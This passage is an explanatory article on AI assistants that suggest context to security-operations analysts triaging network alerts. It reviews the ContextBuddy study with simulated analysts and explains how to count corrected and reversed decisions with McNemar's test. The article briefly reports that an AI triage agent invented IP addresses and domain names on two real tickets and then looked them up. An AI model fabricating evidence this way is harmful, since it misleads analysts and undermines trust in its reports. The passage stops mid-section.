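# AI-suggested context on network alerts: effects on the accuracy of security analysts

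## Network alerts, their context, and how to count a changed decision

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer networks and investigates signs of attack. Monitoring software raises alerts, and analysts decide which ones mark a real attack. To do this, they look up an alert's context, such as which machines exchanged data, how much, and what else happened around the same time. Analysts don't have time to read all of it, so some researchers have built AI assistants that suggest which parts to look at and leave the decision to the analyst. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested such an assistant, mostly on simulated analysts, and reported more accurate decisions. Whether it would help a real SOC depends on more than average accuracy, because an assistant that corrects some decisions can also lead analysts to get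 others wrong.

### From alert to decision

In its *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), the American non-profit MITRE describes the security operations centre (SOC) as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Some organisations staff their own SOC and others buy the service. The work starts with an intrusion detection system, software that compares network traffic or machine logs with the signatures of known attacks, or scores them with a machine-learning model. When something matches, the system produces an alert, a notice that some network activity may be an attack, though most alerts are false alarms. Alerts collect in a SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store of alerts and logs where analysts do most of their work. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine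 Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, put the volume at a few dozen alerts a day in a small organisation to tens of thousands in a large one.

SOCs usually sort their analysts into tiers. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, describe the tier-1 job as a function that takes an alert as input and outputs a classification. The tier-1 analyst, typically junior, either dismisses the alert or escalates it to tier 2, where more experienced analysts investigate in depth and contact the affected customer. A needless escalation wastes a senior colleague's time, while a wrong dismissal can leave an attacker in the network for longer, since higher tiers mostly see only what tier 1 escalates.

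Analysts may dismiss an alert even when the detector is correct. At the commercial SOC studied in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025), analysts escalated only alerts related to successful attacks. They dismissed alerts about harmless scans, minor policy breaches and failed attacks, as well as alerts in which the detector had mistaken legitimate websites for attackers' control servers.

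The same field study recorded five tier-1 analysts thinking aloud through 400 investigations. In one, the SIEM listed a detector's alert that an internal machine seemed to have visited many malicious domains within a short time. The analyst opened the log of web requests and found that every reply carried the code 404, which means that the requested page does not exist. The machine had fetched nothing from the domains, so the analyst could dismiss the alert without finding out whether they were malicious. Analysts gave a 404 as their direct reason for dismissal in 24 investigations. If the replies had carried content, the analyst would have needed to check the domains against an outside reputation service such as VirusTotal, search for other alerts on the same machine, and then send the findings up to tier 2 unless they ruled out an infection.

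### Context, and why choosing it is hard

Context is the further information an analyst consults to judge an alert. In the case above, the reply code and the domains' reputation were both context, although the analyst never needed the reputation.

Researchers categorize context in different ways. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, whose scheme the field study also uses, list four types: whether the alert is relevant to the customer, what other alerts exist, how the internal machine has behaved, and what evidence there is about the attack and the attacker. Singh and colleagues worked from public datasets of network traffic, so they grouped the datasets' columns into context categories, such as packet counts or payload information (the payload is the content that a packet carries). An analyst in their experiments requests a whole category at a time. These categories cover less than the context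 a person in a SOC uses. Albanese and colleagues also include the business's most important assets, the kinds of users it has and the rules it must comply with, none of which appear in a traffic record.

An analyst has to choose what to look up before knowing what it will show. Experience helps, but much of it is tacit, and Kersten and colleagues found no clear framework in the literature for what to collect at which stage. Many SOCs write playbooks, documents that set out the steps for a given kind of alert, but these go out of date or cover only generic cases, so analysts differ in what they check. In the 400 recorded investigations, they looked at the behaviour of the internal machine 97% of the time, but at each of the other three types of information only 48% to 58% of the time. Eight times, one analyst opened a log, checked an address found in it, realised it was the wrong log and started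 again.

Most alerts are harmless and a single cue often settles them, so stopping early is a sensible habit except on the rare alert where the first cue misleads. In the field study, the median investigation took four actions, and the median for alerts from attacks that the researchers had planted was eight. What an analyst chooses to read does seem to affect the result. In the 2023 experiment, tier-1 analysts who followed a set order of checks classified alerts more accurately than those who did not.

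### Data, suggestions and verdicts

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of 119 records, sorts AI tools for SOCs by the stage of work they serve: alert filtering, triage, alert correlation, and support from generative AI. For studying the accuracy of analysts' decisions, it is more useful to sort the tools by what they show the analyst.

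A support tool can supply more data about an alert, which SOC staff call enrichment. The tool that Kersten and colleagues built into their partner's SIEM automatically fetches simple facts about an alert and prepares searches that the analyst can run with a click, such as a search for how often the same alert has fired before.

ContextBuddy suggests which categories of context data to look at for a new alert. It learns from records of past investigations which categories analysts requested for each kind of alert. It does not classify the alert.

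The AI can also give a verdict, which is its own classification of the alert. The AI agent that Albanese and colleagues tried on ten real tickets from a university SOC proposed a triage decision and gave a severity rating.

Actual tools mix supplied data, verdicts and suggestions. Albanese and colleagues' agent both enriched the tickets and judged them, and the SIEM add-on displays four tabs, one for each type of information, which also serve as a reminder of what the analyst has not yet read. The three are still worth separating because they go wrong in different ways. Supplied data can be false. On two of the ten tickets, the agent produced irrelevant associations or invented indicators, including IP addresses and domain names that did not belong to the case, and then looked up the invented indicators. A verdict can also be wrong, but a suggestion is harder to fault because it can mislead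 the analyst even when everything they read after following it is true. The chosen data may happen to resemble an attack, or happen not to.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose an analyst works through 1,000 alerts, of which 50 mark real attacks. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| | Analyst escalates | Analyst dismisses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert marks an attack | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives | 50 |
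| Alert is harmless | 20 false positives | 930 true negatives | 950 |

A "positive" here is a decision that an alert is an attack. True positives are attacks that the analyst recognised, and false negatives are attacks that the analyst missed. False positives are harmless alerts that the analyst took for attacks, and true negatives are harmless alerts that the analyst dismissed. The term "false positive" causes some confusion because SOC staff also use it for the detector's mistakes. All 950 harmless alerts are false positives of the detector, but only the 20 that the analyst took for attacks are false positives in the sense used here.

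Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: 970 of 1,000, or 97%. That sounds excellent until one notices that an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would score 95%. Where attacks are rare, researchers therefore report two further measures. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that were attacks, 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of attacks that the analyst escalated, 40 of 50, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

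F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an analyst who escalates every alert, with perfect recall but 5% precision, gets a low F1. If a task has several attack classes, one can compute the scores for each class and average them.

F1 gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight. Few SOC managers would agree with that weighting, and it becomes a problem when an assistant reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

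### Counting changed decisions

The same analyst now reconsiders the 1,000 alerts with an AI assistant. Each decision can be right or wrong before the AI's input and right or wrong after it, which gives four outcomes. The last two columns show invented results for two assistants, A and B.

| Before | After | Outcome | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Stayed right | 970 | 952 |
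| Wrong | Right | Correction | 10 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | Reversal | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Stayed wrong | 20 | 2 |

The decisions that were right before are those that stayed right plus the reversals. The decisions that are right afterwards are those that stayed right plus the corrections. Subtract, and the decisions that stayed right drop out:

change in accuracy = (corrections − reversals) / number of alerts

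The change in accuracy is (10 − 0) / 1,000 for assistant A and (28 − 18) / 1,000 for assistant B. Both raise accuracy by one percentage point, from 97% to 98%, so they look the same in a study that reports only accuracy.

A and B could differ a great deal in practice. If A's ten corrections are five missed attacks and five false alarms, the analyst misses 5 attacks instead of 10. Suppose B corrects all 20 false alarms and eight of the ten missed attacks, but its 18 reversals are all attacks that the analyst had rightly escalated and now dismisses. The analyst then misses 20 attacks, twice as many as with no assistance. Yet F1 rises in both cases, from 0.73 to 0.82 with A and to 0.75 with B. It is therefore useful to know both how many reversals there were and which way they went.

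When the task has only two possible answers, every revision (any change of decision) is either a correction or a reversal. With several classes, an analyst can also switch from one wrong class to another, which doesn't change accuracy. The table requires paired decisions, made by the same person on the same case with and without the AI. An experiment that gives the AI to one group and withholds it from another can measure only the net difference, not the number of reversals.

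Medical researchers have counted changed decisions this way for some time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. Performance improved overall, but the experts replaced a correct assessment with an inaccurate one after wrong AI guidance at a rate of about 7%. An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. A few of the experts' changes might have happened without the AI, since people do not repeat their estimates exactly after two weeks. A group that judged the images twice with no AI would have shown how many.

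The pathologists saw something close to a verdict. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* offers a rough parallel for an AI that directs attention. Participants' accuracy generally fell when they saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, and rose again once they also saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. A heatmap is not a suggested context category, but this result makes it hard to assume that directing people to information is harmless.

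### Over-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice when the person would have done better without it. Much of it comes from automation bias, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the *International AI Safety Report* as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. An error of commission is acting on incorrect advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An assistant that suggests context could plausibly cause omissions if analysts read only the suggested categories and skip the one they needed to judge the alert correctly.

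Reversals can be counted, and over-reliance is one explanation for them, but either can occur without the other. An analyst who follows a reasonable suggestion, reads accurate data and draws the wrong conclusion has produced a reversal without receiving any wrong advice. An analyst who sees a wrong verdict before forming a view may over-rely on it without a reversal being recorded, because there was no first decision to reverse. Analysts can also under-rely on AI, ignoring help that would have corrected them. Singh and colleagues expect this particularly of experienced analysts who distrust AI.

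Bengio and colleagues report that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated, and that the bias seems to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one randomised experiment they cite, with 2,784 participants on an annotation task, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

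The effect can be very large when the advice is a verdict. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside ratings presented as an AI's. Wrong ratings cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers had invented the AI, making its first ten ratings correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The figures therefore measure how people respond to bad advice, which a real product would give at a different rate.

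Almost all of this evidence comes from outside security. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says few studies have examined how displaying an AI's confidence changes analysts' decisions to escalate, particularly where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

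## How the simulated analysts and the ContextBuddy assistant were built

Singh and colleagues at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, released *ContextBuddy* in June 2025. Their team studies how people and AI can work together in SOCs. CSIRO's project page, *CINTEL for Cybersecurity*, calls the approach "AI-in-the-loop", meaning that the AI supports a person's decisions instead of a person supervising the AI's decisions.

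The paper is a preprint, posted online without peer review, and no journal or conference seems to have published it since. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, a January 2026 paper on evaluating reports for SOCs, still cites the preprint. In August 2026, the University of Queensland's list of the first author's publications included a conference paper from that year on language models in SOCs, but not *ContextBuddy*. The CSIRO project page doesn't list it either. Such lists are often incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that no reviewed version exists.

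### Why simulate the analysts

An assistant that learns from past investigations needs many records of what analysts looked up and in what order. Such records are hard to get from people. The field study at a commercial SOC recorded 400 investigations, while Singh and colleagues used 6,000, training their assistant separately on 20 subsets of data with 300 recorded investigations each.

Using simulated analysts also makes the comparison cleaner. The same simulated analyst can investigate an alert alone and then again with suggestions, with nothing else changed and no memory of the first attempt. A person would remember the alert unless the attempts were some weeks apart. Pairing the two decisions makes it possible to count corrections and reversals.

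Because the analysts are simulated, the results apply to people only to the extent that people choose and read context as the programs do. Singh and colleagues leave experiments with SOC analysts to future work.

### One investigation, step by step

Each alert in the simulation is one labelled network flow, the record of a single exchange of packets between two machines. The simulated analyst investigates it using a policy, which selects what to look up next, and a classifier, which labels the alert based on the information collected.

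The analyst starts with a few features of the flow. In HIKARI-2021, one of the two datasets, it starts with 11, including the port numbers at both ends, the duration, and the number of packets sent each way. Its policy then either requests a context category or stops and classifies the alert. The analyst may collect every category or only some of them.

The classifier is XGBoost, a common machine-learning method that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It gives a probability for every class. The class with the highest probability becomes the analyst's decision, and that probability is the analyst's confidence. Because a classifier expects a fixed set of inputs, each combination of categories needs its own. HIKARI-2021 has nine categories and therefore 512 possible combinations, counting the one with no added context. Singh and colleagues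 trained the classifiers in advance, and the analysts reused them unchanged. (A table of the alerts in their later user study names a random forest, a different tree-based method, as the classifier that the simulated analysts used. The description of the simulation itself names XGBoost.)

The researchers trained the classifiers on 120,000 examples, repeating examples of the rarer attacks so that every class had equal numbers. This is a normal way to handle rare classes, but the resulting probabilities are suited to traffic in which each attack type is as common as harmless traffic. A confidence of 0.9 therefore does not mean that nine in ten such decisions would be right on ordinary traffic.

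Singh and colleagues print one investigation as an example. The flow ran from port 50967 on one machine to port 53 on another, lasted 0.026 seconds, and included two packets from the machine that started it. The analyst requested packet counts. These showed two data-carrying packets in each direction and a rate of 77.19 packets per second from the first machine. With this information, the classifier gave the harmless class a probability of 0.89. The analyst then requested payload information and learned, among other things, that the smallest and largest payloads from the first machine were both 36 bytes. The probability rose to 1.0, and the analyst classified the alert as benign, which was correct. (The caption gives the final confidence as 90%, which fits the previous step better.)

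The analyst could have calculated the requested packet rate, 77.19 per second, from numbers it already had, by dividing two packets by 0.02591 seconds. A human analyst would probably have suspected an ordinary name lookup before requesting any data, because port 53 is the usual port for DNS, the system that translates names such as those of websites into network addresses. The simulated analyst has no information about networks beyond the patterns that its classifier found in labelled flows.

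### The investigation as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical form for a task like this is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each step. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

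where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Singh and colleagues used 0.99.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must hold everything relevant from earlier steps. Here it contains the features collected so far, the current confidence, and the share of actions that were repeats. It also contains a counter for each category, which is 0 before the analyst requests that category, 1 after one request, and 2 after two or more. At each step, the analyst can request one category or classify the alert.

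The policy starts out knowing nothing about which requests are useful. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting towards those that earn more reward, so the reward largely determines what kind of analyst results. These are the values that Singh and colleagues state:

| What the analyst does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Requests any category | −0.02 |
| Requests a category for the first time | +0.2 |
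| Repeats a request | −0.5 |
| Becomes more confident | + the increase |
| Classifies correctly with high confidence | +10 |
| Classifies correctly with lower confidence | +5 |
| Classifies without requesting any context | −5 |

The formula also includes a base reward for a correct classification and a base penalty for a wrong one. Higher confidence increases whichever applies, so a confident mistake receives a larger penalty than a hesitant one. Like F1, the formula gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, so both receive the same penalty at equal confidence.

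Two signs in the printed formula contradict these descriptions. The terms for repeated requests and for classifying without context are subtracted, but their listed values are already negative, so the formula as printed adds 0.5 to the analyst's reward for repeating a request and 5 for classifying without context. This is most likely a misprint, because a program trained on that formula could have increased its reward by repeating requests, yet the analysts took only nine actions per alert on average.

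With the intended signs, the request for payload information in the example earned 0.2 for being in a new category, lost 0.02 for being a request, and gained 0.11 because confidence rose from 0.89 to 1.0, for a total of 0.29. The classification then earned 10 for being correct and confident, 1.0 for the confidence itself, and the base reward.

If the extra category had instead left the analyst's confidence unchanged, the request would still have earned 0.18. Delaying a final reward of 11 by one step reduces its value by 0.11 through discounting, and by somewhat more once the base reward is included. The gain and the loss are close, so the reward gives an analyst little reason to stop early.

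The average of nine actions fits this reading. One of the nine is the classification, which leaves about eight requests, and the datasets offer nine and ten categories. Unless many requests were repeats, a typical simulated analyst had read most of the available context before deciding, and the assistant often had only one or two unread categories left to suggest. The professionals in the field study took a median of four actions, although these were not the same kind of action as the simulated analysts'.

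### Three ways to learn a policy

Singh and colleagues trained analysts with three standard reinforcement learning methods, which gave them some variety in how the analysts investigate.

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains two networks together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current state. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat an action in similar states if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The difference between the actual and predicted reward is called the advantage.

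Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works in much the same way but limits how far one round of training can change the policy. Without this limit, a few lucky investigations could push the policy far in a bad direction, and the next round would then use investigations carried out with that bad policy.

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total reward to expect from taking each action in a given state and acting well afterwards. It has no actor and chooses the action with the highest estimate. During training it also takes some random actions so that it can correct its estimates for good actions it has rated poorly.

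All three used small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Training ran for up to 300,000 steps and ended sooner if the analyst reached a set level of reward. An analyst trained on only 500 alerts, so it saw the same alerts many times.

### The data

Singh and colleagues took 16,000 flows from each of the two datasets, HIKARI-2021 and UNSW-NB15, to use as alerts. Every flow in the datasets has a label, which serves as the correct answer for the reward during training and for scoring afterwards.

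| | HIKARI-2021 | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial features | 11 | 6 |
| Context categories | 9 | 10 |
| Classes | 6 | 8 |
| Examples of attack classes | Password guessing, probing, hidden cryptocurrency mining | Exploits, backdoors, denial of service, reconnaissance |

Most of the categories are technical properties of the flow, such as the sizes of packet headers, the gaps between packets, or the lengths of active and idle periods. UNSW-NB15 also has a category that counts recent connections between the same machines and ports, which is a little closer to the history a SOC analyst would look up. The researchers chose other groupings to suit the learning programs. For example, UNSW-NB15 records a flow's protocol in 144 yes-or-no columns, which the researchers divided alphabetically into two categories to keep each at a manageable size. TCP, UDP and ICMP, which carry most internet traffic,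 are all in the second category, so a simulated analyst that requests the first learns mainly whether the flow used an obscure protocol.

The researchers divided each dataset's 16,000 alerts into ten subsets of 1,600, keeping the original class proportions. Each subset had 1,500 "historical" alerts for training and 100 "new" alerts for testing. Three analysts split the historical alerts, 500 each, and were all tested on the same 100 new ones. Singh and colleagues appear to have repeated this for each learning method, since they report three A2C analysts per subset and average each method's results over three analysts.

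Giving the analysts different histories imitates a team whose members have worked on different cases. Singh and colleagues chose 500 alerts because that number made the analysts reasonably accurate without very long training. They describe the simulated analysts as equivalent to trained, high-performing ones, but their only evidence is the simulated analysts' accuracy on labelled flows.

### How ContextBuddy learned from the analysts

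ContextBuddy learned its policy from recorded demonstrations, a method called imitation learning, and received none of these rewards. Each demonstration, or trajectory, lists the states that an analyst passed through in one investigation and the action it took in each. The policy is trained to imitate every demonstration, including any that ended in a wrong classification, unless someone removes those first.

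For each subset, the assistant learned from 300 trajectories, 100 from each of three analysts. At nine actions per investigation, that is about 2,700 state-action pairs. Singh and colleagues describe the trajectories as coming from the analysts' training phase, so the assistant should not have seen the subset's 100 new alerts, which were used to test it.

They compared three imitation methods. Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as ordinary labelled examples, with the state as input and the analyst's action as the correct output. It chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, which means minimising

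−Σ log π(a | s)

over all recorded pairs of a state s and an action a. If analysts requested payload information in 80 out of 100 similar states, the cloned policy will request it about 80% of the time. The known weakness of the method is that errors build up. One unusual request can leave the assistant with a combination of categories that no analyst ever held, and it then has no example to follow. With hundreds of possible combinations and only 2,700 pairs, this could happen fairly often.

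In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the assistant practises by investigating alerts itself. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the assistant's state-action pairs from those of the analysts, and the assistant earns more reward when the discriminator rates its actions as more like an analyst's. Training alternates between the two, and the discriminator has to detect subtler differences as the assistant improves. Because the assistant experiences the consequences of its own choices, it can learn to return to familiar situations after an unusual choice.

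Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses the same contest to recover a reward function that would explain the analysts' behaviour. It builds the discriminator in a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that an analyst produced the pair, π is the assistant's current policy, and f is a learned function that acts as a reward. The discriminator can improve only by improving f. After training, one can extract f and use it to train a new policy, for instance if the task has changed. GAIL provides no such reusable reward, because once the imitation is perfect, its discriminator can only output one half for every pair.

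Singh and colleagues trained GAIL and AIRL for 200,000 steps, updating the discriminator ten times per round. They tested training lengths from 50,000 to 300,000 steps and saw no significant improvement beyond 200,000.

The researchers first trained all three methods on demonstrations from A2C analysts alone. They then retrained GAIL and AIRL on a mixture of 100 trajectories from an analyst of each type, calling these versions GAIL_ALL and AIRL_ALL. Both kinds of training used 300 trajectories per subset, so GAIL_ALL had more varied demonstrations than GAIL but the same number of them.

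### The assistant on its own

ContextBuddy is designed to suggest categories, but it can also run a whole investigation, with a classifier labeling the alert based on the categories ContextBuddy chose. Singh and colleagues ran it this way to check whether it had learned anything worth suggesting, and compared its decisions with those of the analysts it had imitated.

The simulated analysts performed similarly. A2C and PPO did best on both datasets, but the only significant difference was A2C's lead over DQN on UNSW-NB15. UNSW-NB15 was much harder than HIKARI-2021. The analysts' F1 on HIKARI-2021 was already at least 0.96, which left little room for improvement, while on UNSW-NB15 it was only about 0.45 to 0.78 for difficult attack types such as exploits and backdoors.

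On HIKARI-2021, most comparisons between assistants and analysts showed no significant difference, but GAIL_ALL made significantly more correct decisions than the A2C analysts (p = 0.002) and the DQN analysts (p < 0.001). It was 1.3% ahead of PPO. On UNSW-NB15, the differences were clearer, and both GAIL and GAIL_ALL outperformed several analysts.

The size of these advantages is harder to judge from the reported effect sizes. Singh and colleagues compared correct and incorrect decisions with McNemar's test, which considers only the alerts that one side got right and the other got wrong. They report each effect size as Cohen's g, which is the share of those alerts that the better side got right, minus one half. By that definition g cannot exceed 0.5, yet they report 0.96 and 1.0 for GAIL_ALL against DQN, and 4.84 for A2C against DQN, so they must have calculated something else under that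 name. The p-values still suggest that the differences are not due to chance, but these effect sizes can't be used to judge how much the differences would matter.

The error counts are more informative. On UNSW-NB15, GAIL_ALL produced over 40% fewer false negatives than the DQN analysts, and the trends were similar against the other two types. But the imitation-trained assistants produced more false positives, especially the versions of GAIL and AIRL that learned from A2C alone. GAIL_ALL seems to have avoided much of this increase, since Singh and colleagues report a drop of 10 to 15% relative to PPO, apparently in false positives.

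The assistant can be more accurate than the analysts it imitated, which Singh and colleagues attribute to variety. Even the A2C-only versions had learned from three analysts with different histories, and GAIL_ALL had also learned from three learning methods. If one analyst had a poor habit that the others did not share, the mixture would dilute it. Another possible explanation is that the assistant read more categories. If it used the same classifiers as the analysts, their accuracy could differ only because of which categories they read or how many. An assistant that read more would then look more skilful without choosing better.

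GAIL_ALL also had a slightly higher median confidence (0.993) than every type of analyst (0.992 for PPO, 0.991 for A2C and 0.983 for DQN). Both GAIL_ALL and the analysts therefore made at least half of their decisions with near certainty.

Singh and colleagues also compare ContextBuddy with three earlier studies that applied transformers or large language models to UNSW-NB15, with F1 scores of 0.74, 0.59 and 0.56, and suggest that ContextBuddy classifies better. These comparisons are loose, because selecting different flows or classes can change the score considerably. The comparison with the simulated analysts is fairer, because they were given the same alerts. Based on that comparison, Singh and colleagues chose GAIL_ALL for all their later experiments, with simulated analysts and with people.

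## How much accuracy the simulated analysts gained

Singh and colleagues chose GAIL_ALL as the assistant and had it advise the simulated analysts. An analyst first investigated an alert alone and classified it. The analyst could then add the context ContextBuddy suggested and classify the alert again.

### When the analysts considered a suggestion

The researchers varied how often this second step happened:

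| Condition | When the analyst considers a suggestion |
|---|---|
| Alone | Never |
| Always | On every alert |
| Random | Half the time, by chance |
| Low confidence | Only if confidence in the first decision is below a threshold |

They ran the low-confidence condition with four thresholds: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

As a general rule, after considering a suggestion, the analyst kept the new decision only if it was more confident in it than in the first. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst labels a flow an exploit with a confidence of 0.62, and the suggested context changes the label to backdoor. The analyst switches to backdoor if the new confidence is 0.71, but stays with exploit if it is 0.58. The rule has to rely on confidence because the analyst doesn't know the correct label.

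A confidence of 0.6 is well above chance in these datasets. A classifier with no information would give each of HIKARI-2021's six classes a probability of about 0.17, and each of UNSW-NB15's eight classes 0.125. At 0.6, the chosen class is also at least 0.2 ahead of the next most likely one.

The median confidence was 0.98 or higher for every type of analyst, well above these thresholds, so the low-confidence conditions did not affect at least half of the first decisions. Even in the "always" condition, an analyst with a confidence of 0.98 could change its decision only if it was more confident in the new one. Most of the changes therefore probably came from the minority of alerts on which the analyst was unsure.

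The thresholds are also nested, so any alert that qualifies for a suggestion at 0.6 qualifies at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 too. If the assistant makes the same suggestions each time, the difference in accuracy between the 0.8 and 0.9 conditions comes entirely from alerts with a first confidence between those two values. Comparing the conditions can therefore show at which confidence levels suggestions help.

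### The gains on each dataset

The abstract of the paper summarises the simulation with one set of figures for each dataset:

| | HIKARI-2021 | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Up 2.5% | Up 9% |
| False negatives | Down 1.5% | Down 10% |
| False positives | Below 1% | Below 1% |

The smaller of the two headline gains, 2.5% on HIKARI-2021, is quite large relative to what was possible. The analysts' F1 was already at least 0.96, so it could have risen by at most 0.04. A 2.5% rise is about 0.024, or at least 60% of the possible gain.

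Working alone, the analysts did much worse on some attacks in UNSW-NB15 than on others. Singh and colleagues single out four classes: Exploits, Backdoors, Generic (attacks on block ciphers, a common kind of encryption) and Analysis (a mixed class that includes port scans and spam). F1 on these classes ranged from 0.46 to 0.81 without suggestions and from 0.78 to 0.91 with them, so the class that started at 0.46 gained at least 0.32 and the one that started at 0.81 gained at most 0.10.

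These class-level scores may be based on few alerts. If backdoors made up 1% of the 1,000 new alerts, there would be only ten, and detecting one that had been missed would raise recall on that class by ten percentage points. Several analysts classified each alert, but they used the same classifiers, so their decisions add less information than the same number of decisions on different alerts would.

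A weak baseline helps an assistant in another way. Let a be the analyst's accuracy alone, c the share of its wrong decisions that suggestions correct, and r the share of its right decisions that they reverse. Then

change in accuracy = c(1 − a) − ra

An assistant that corrects half of an analyst's wrong decisions improves the accuracy of an analyst who is 75% accurate alone if it reverses fewer than about 17% of the right decisions. For an analyst who is 97% accurate, the limit is about 1.5%, because there are fewer errors for the assistant to correct and many more right decisions for it to reverse. The 9% gain on UNSW-NB15 therefore can't be applied to a team that already decides well, even if the assistant performs exactly as it did in the simulation.

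### Missed attacks, false alarms and confidence

The fall in false negatives is the most attractive result for a SOC, but the table's figure for it is ambiguous. "Down 10%" could mean that the analysts missed 90 attacks instead of 100, or that the share of attacks they missed fell by ten percentage points.

Neither reading describes the hardest attacks well. If false positives stayed the same, removing a tenth of the missed attacks would raise F1 from 0.46 to at most 0.54, far below the 0.78 that all four classes reached. The hardest class must therefore have improved much more than the 10% figure implies, or its false positives must also have fallen substantially.

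When researchers score each class separately, an exploit that the analyst labels a backdoor is a false negative for Exploits and a false positive for Backdoors. A SOC analyst who made that mistake would probably still escalate the alert, and a colleague in tier 2 could find the right label. Labelling an exploit as harmless traffic is a far worse mistake. Class-level false negatives can include both kinds of error, so a fall in them does not show how many fewer attacks analysts would dismiss if they had suggestions.

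The abstract reports a false-positive rate below 1%, which is reassuring when there are few alerts. But in a SOC with 10,000 harmless alerts a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 needless escalations daily.

Singh and colleagues also report that the analysts became more confident. The abstract gives an increase of 2% to 3%, but the results section gives different figures, so the exact size is uncertain. The increase must be in the average rather than the median, because the PPO analysts had a median of 0.992, which can rise by less than 1% before it reaches certainty.

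Under the acceptance rule, a simulated analyst keeps a new decision only when it is more confident, so its confidence on an alert can't fall. Even if the suggested context were pure noise, the classifier would sometimes become more confident by chance, and the rule would keep only those decisions, raising average confidence. The abstract's p-value for confidence, below 0.001, is therefore weak evidence that the suggestions were informative. The gain in accuracy is better evidence because the rule does not guarantee it.

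The paper's labels for effect sizes are also generous. Cohen's d, the usual effect size for comparing two averages, is their difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values vary. Singh and colleagues describe a d above 0.30 as large, but the statistician Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. *Benchmarks*, a chapter in an open guide to effect sizes, notes that Cohen considered these labels relative to the field and the purpose of the research. One could argue for a lower standard in alert triage, where small improvements add up over thousands of alerts, but by the usual convention 0.30 is closer to small than to medium.

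### McNemar's test and Cohen's g

Singh and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether the change in accuracy could be due to chance. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for assessing clinical AI, describes it as a test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, such as those of two classifiers run on the same data. The test uses only discordant pairs, in which one result is right and the other wrong. When an analyst's answers with and without suggestions are compared, these pairs are the corrections and the reversals.

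The test starts from the assumption that suggestions make no difference to accuracy. Each discordant pair is then equally likely to be a correction or a reversal, like the toss of a fair coin. With b corrections and c reversals, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the coin is fair. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* recommends calculating it directly from the coin-toss probabilities with fewer than about 20 discordant pairs, because the χ² approximation is then unreliable.

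The two invented assistants from the first section both raised accuracy from 97% to 98%. Assistant A made ten corrections and no reversals. If corrections and reversals were equally likely, the probability of all ten changes going the same way would be 0.002. Assistant B made 28 corrections and 18 reversals, which gives a χ² of 1.76 and a p-value of about 0.18. The same gain is strong evidence of improvement for A but weak evidence for B, because B's gain is the difference between two much larger numbers.

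A small p-value does not show how many corrections there were for each reversal. The documentation for easystats, a family of statistics packages for the programming language R, includes an example with 1,600 pairs of results from two screening tests. The tests disagreed on 236 pairs, which split 150 to 86. The p-value is about 0.00004, but the ratio is less than two to one. If these were an analyst's decisions, the assistant would have turned 86 right decisions into wrong ones, and the net gain in accuracy would still be highly statistically significant.

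Cohen's g measures how uneven the split is. Mangiafico, in *Cohen's g and odds ratio for paired contingency tables*, gives the formula:

g = b / (b + c) − 0.5

Here b / (b + c) is the share of discordant pairs that are corrections. To get the number of corrections per reversal, rearrange the formula:

b / c = (0.5 + g) / (0.5 − g)

A g of 0.4 means that corrections make up 0.9 of the discordant pairs, or nine corrections for every reversal. The relationship is steep towards the top of the range:

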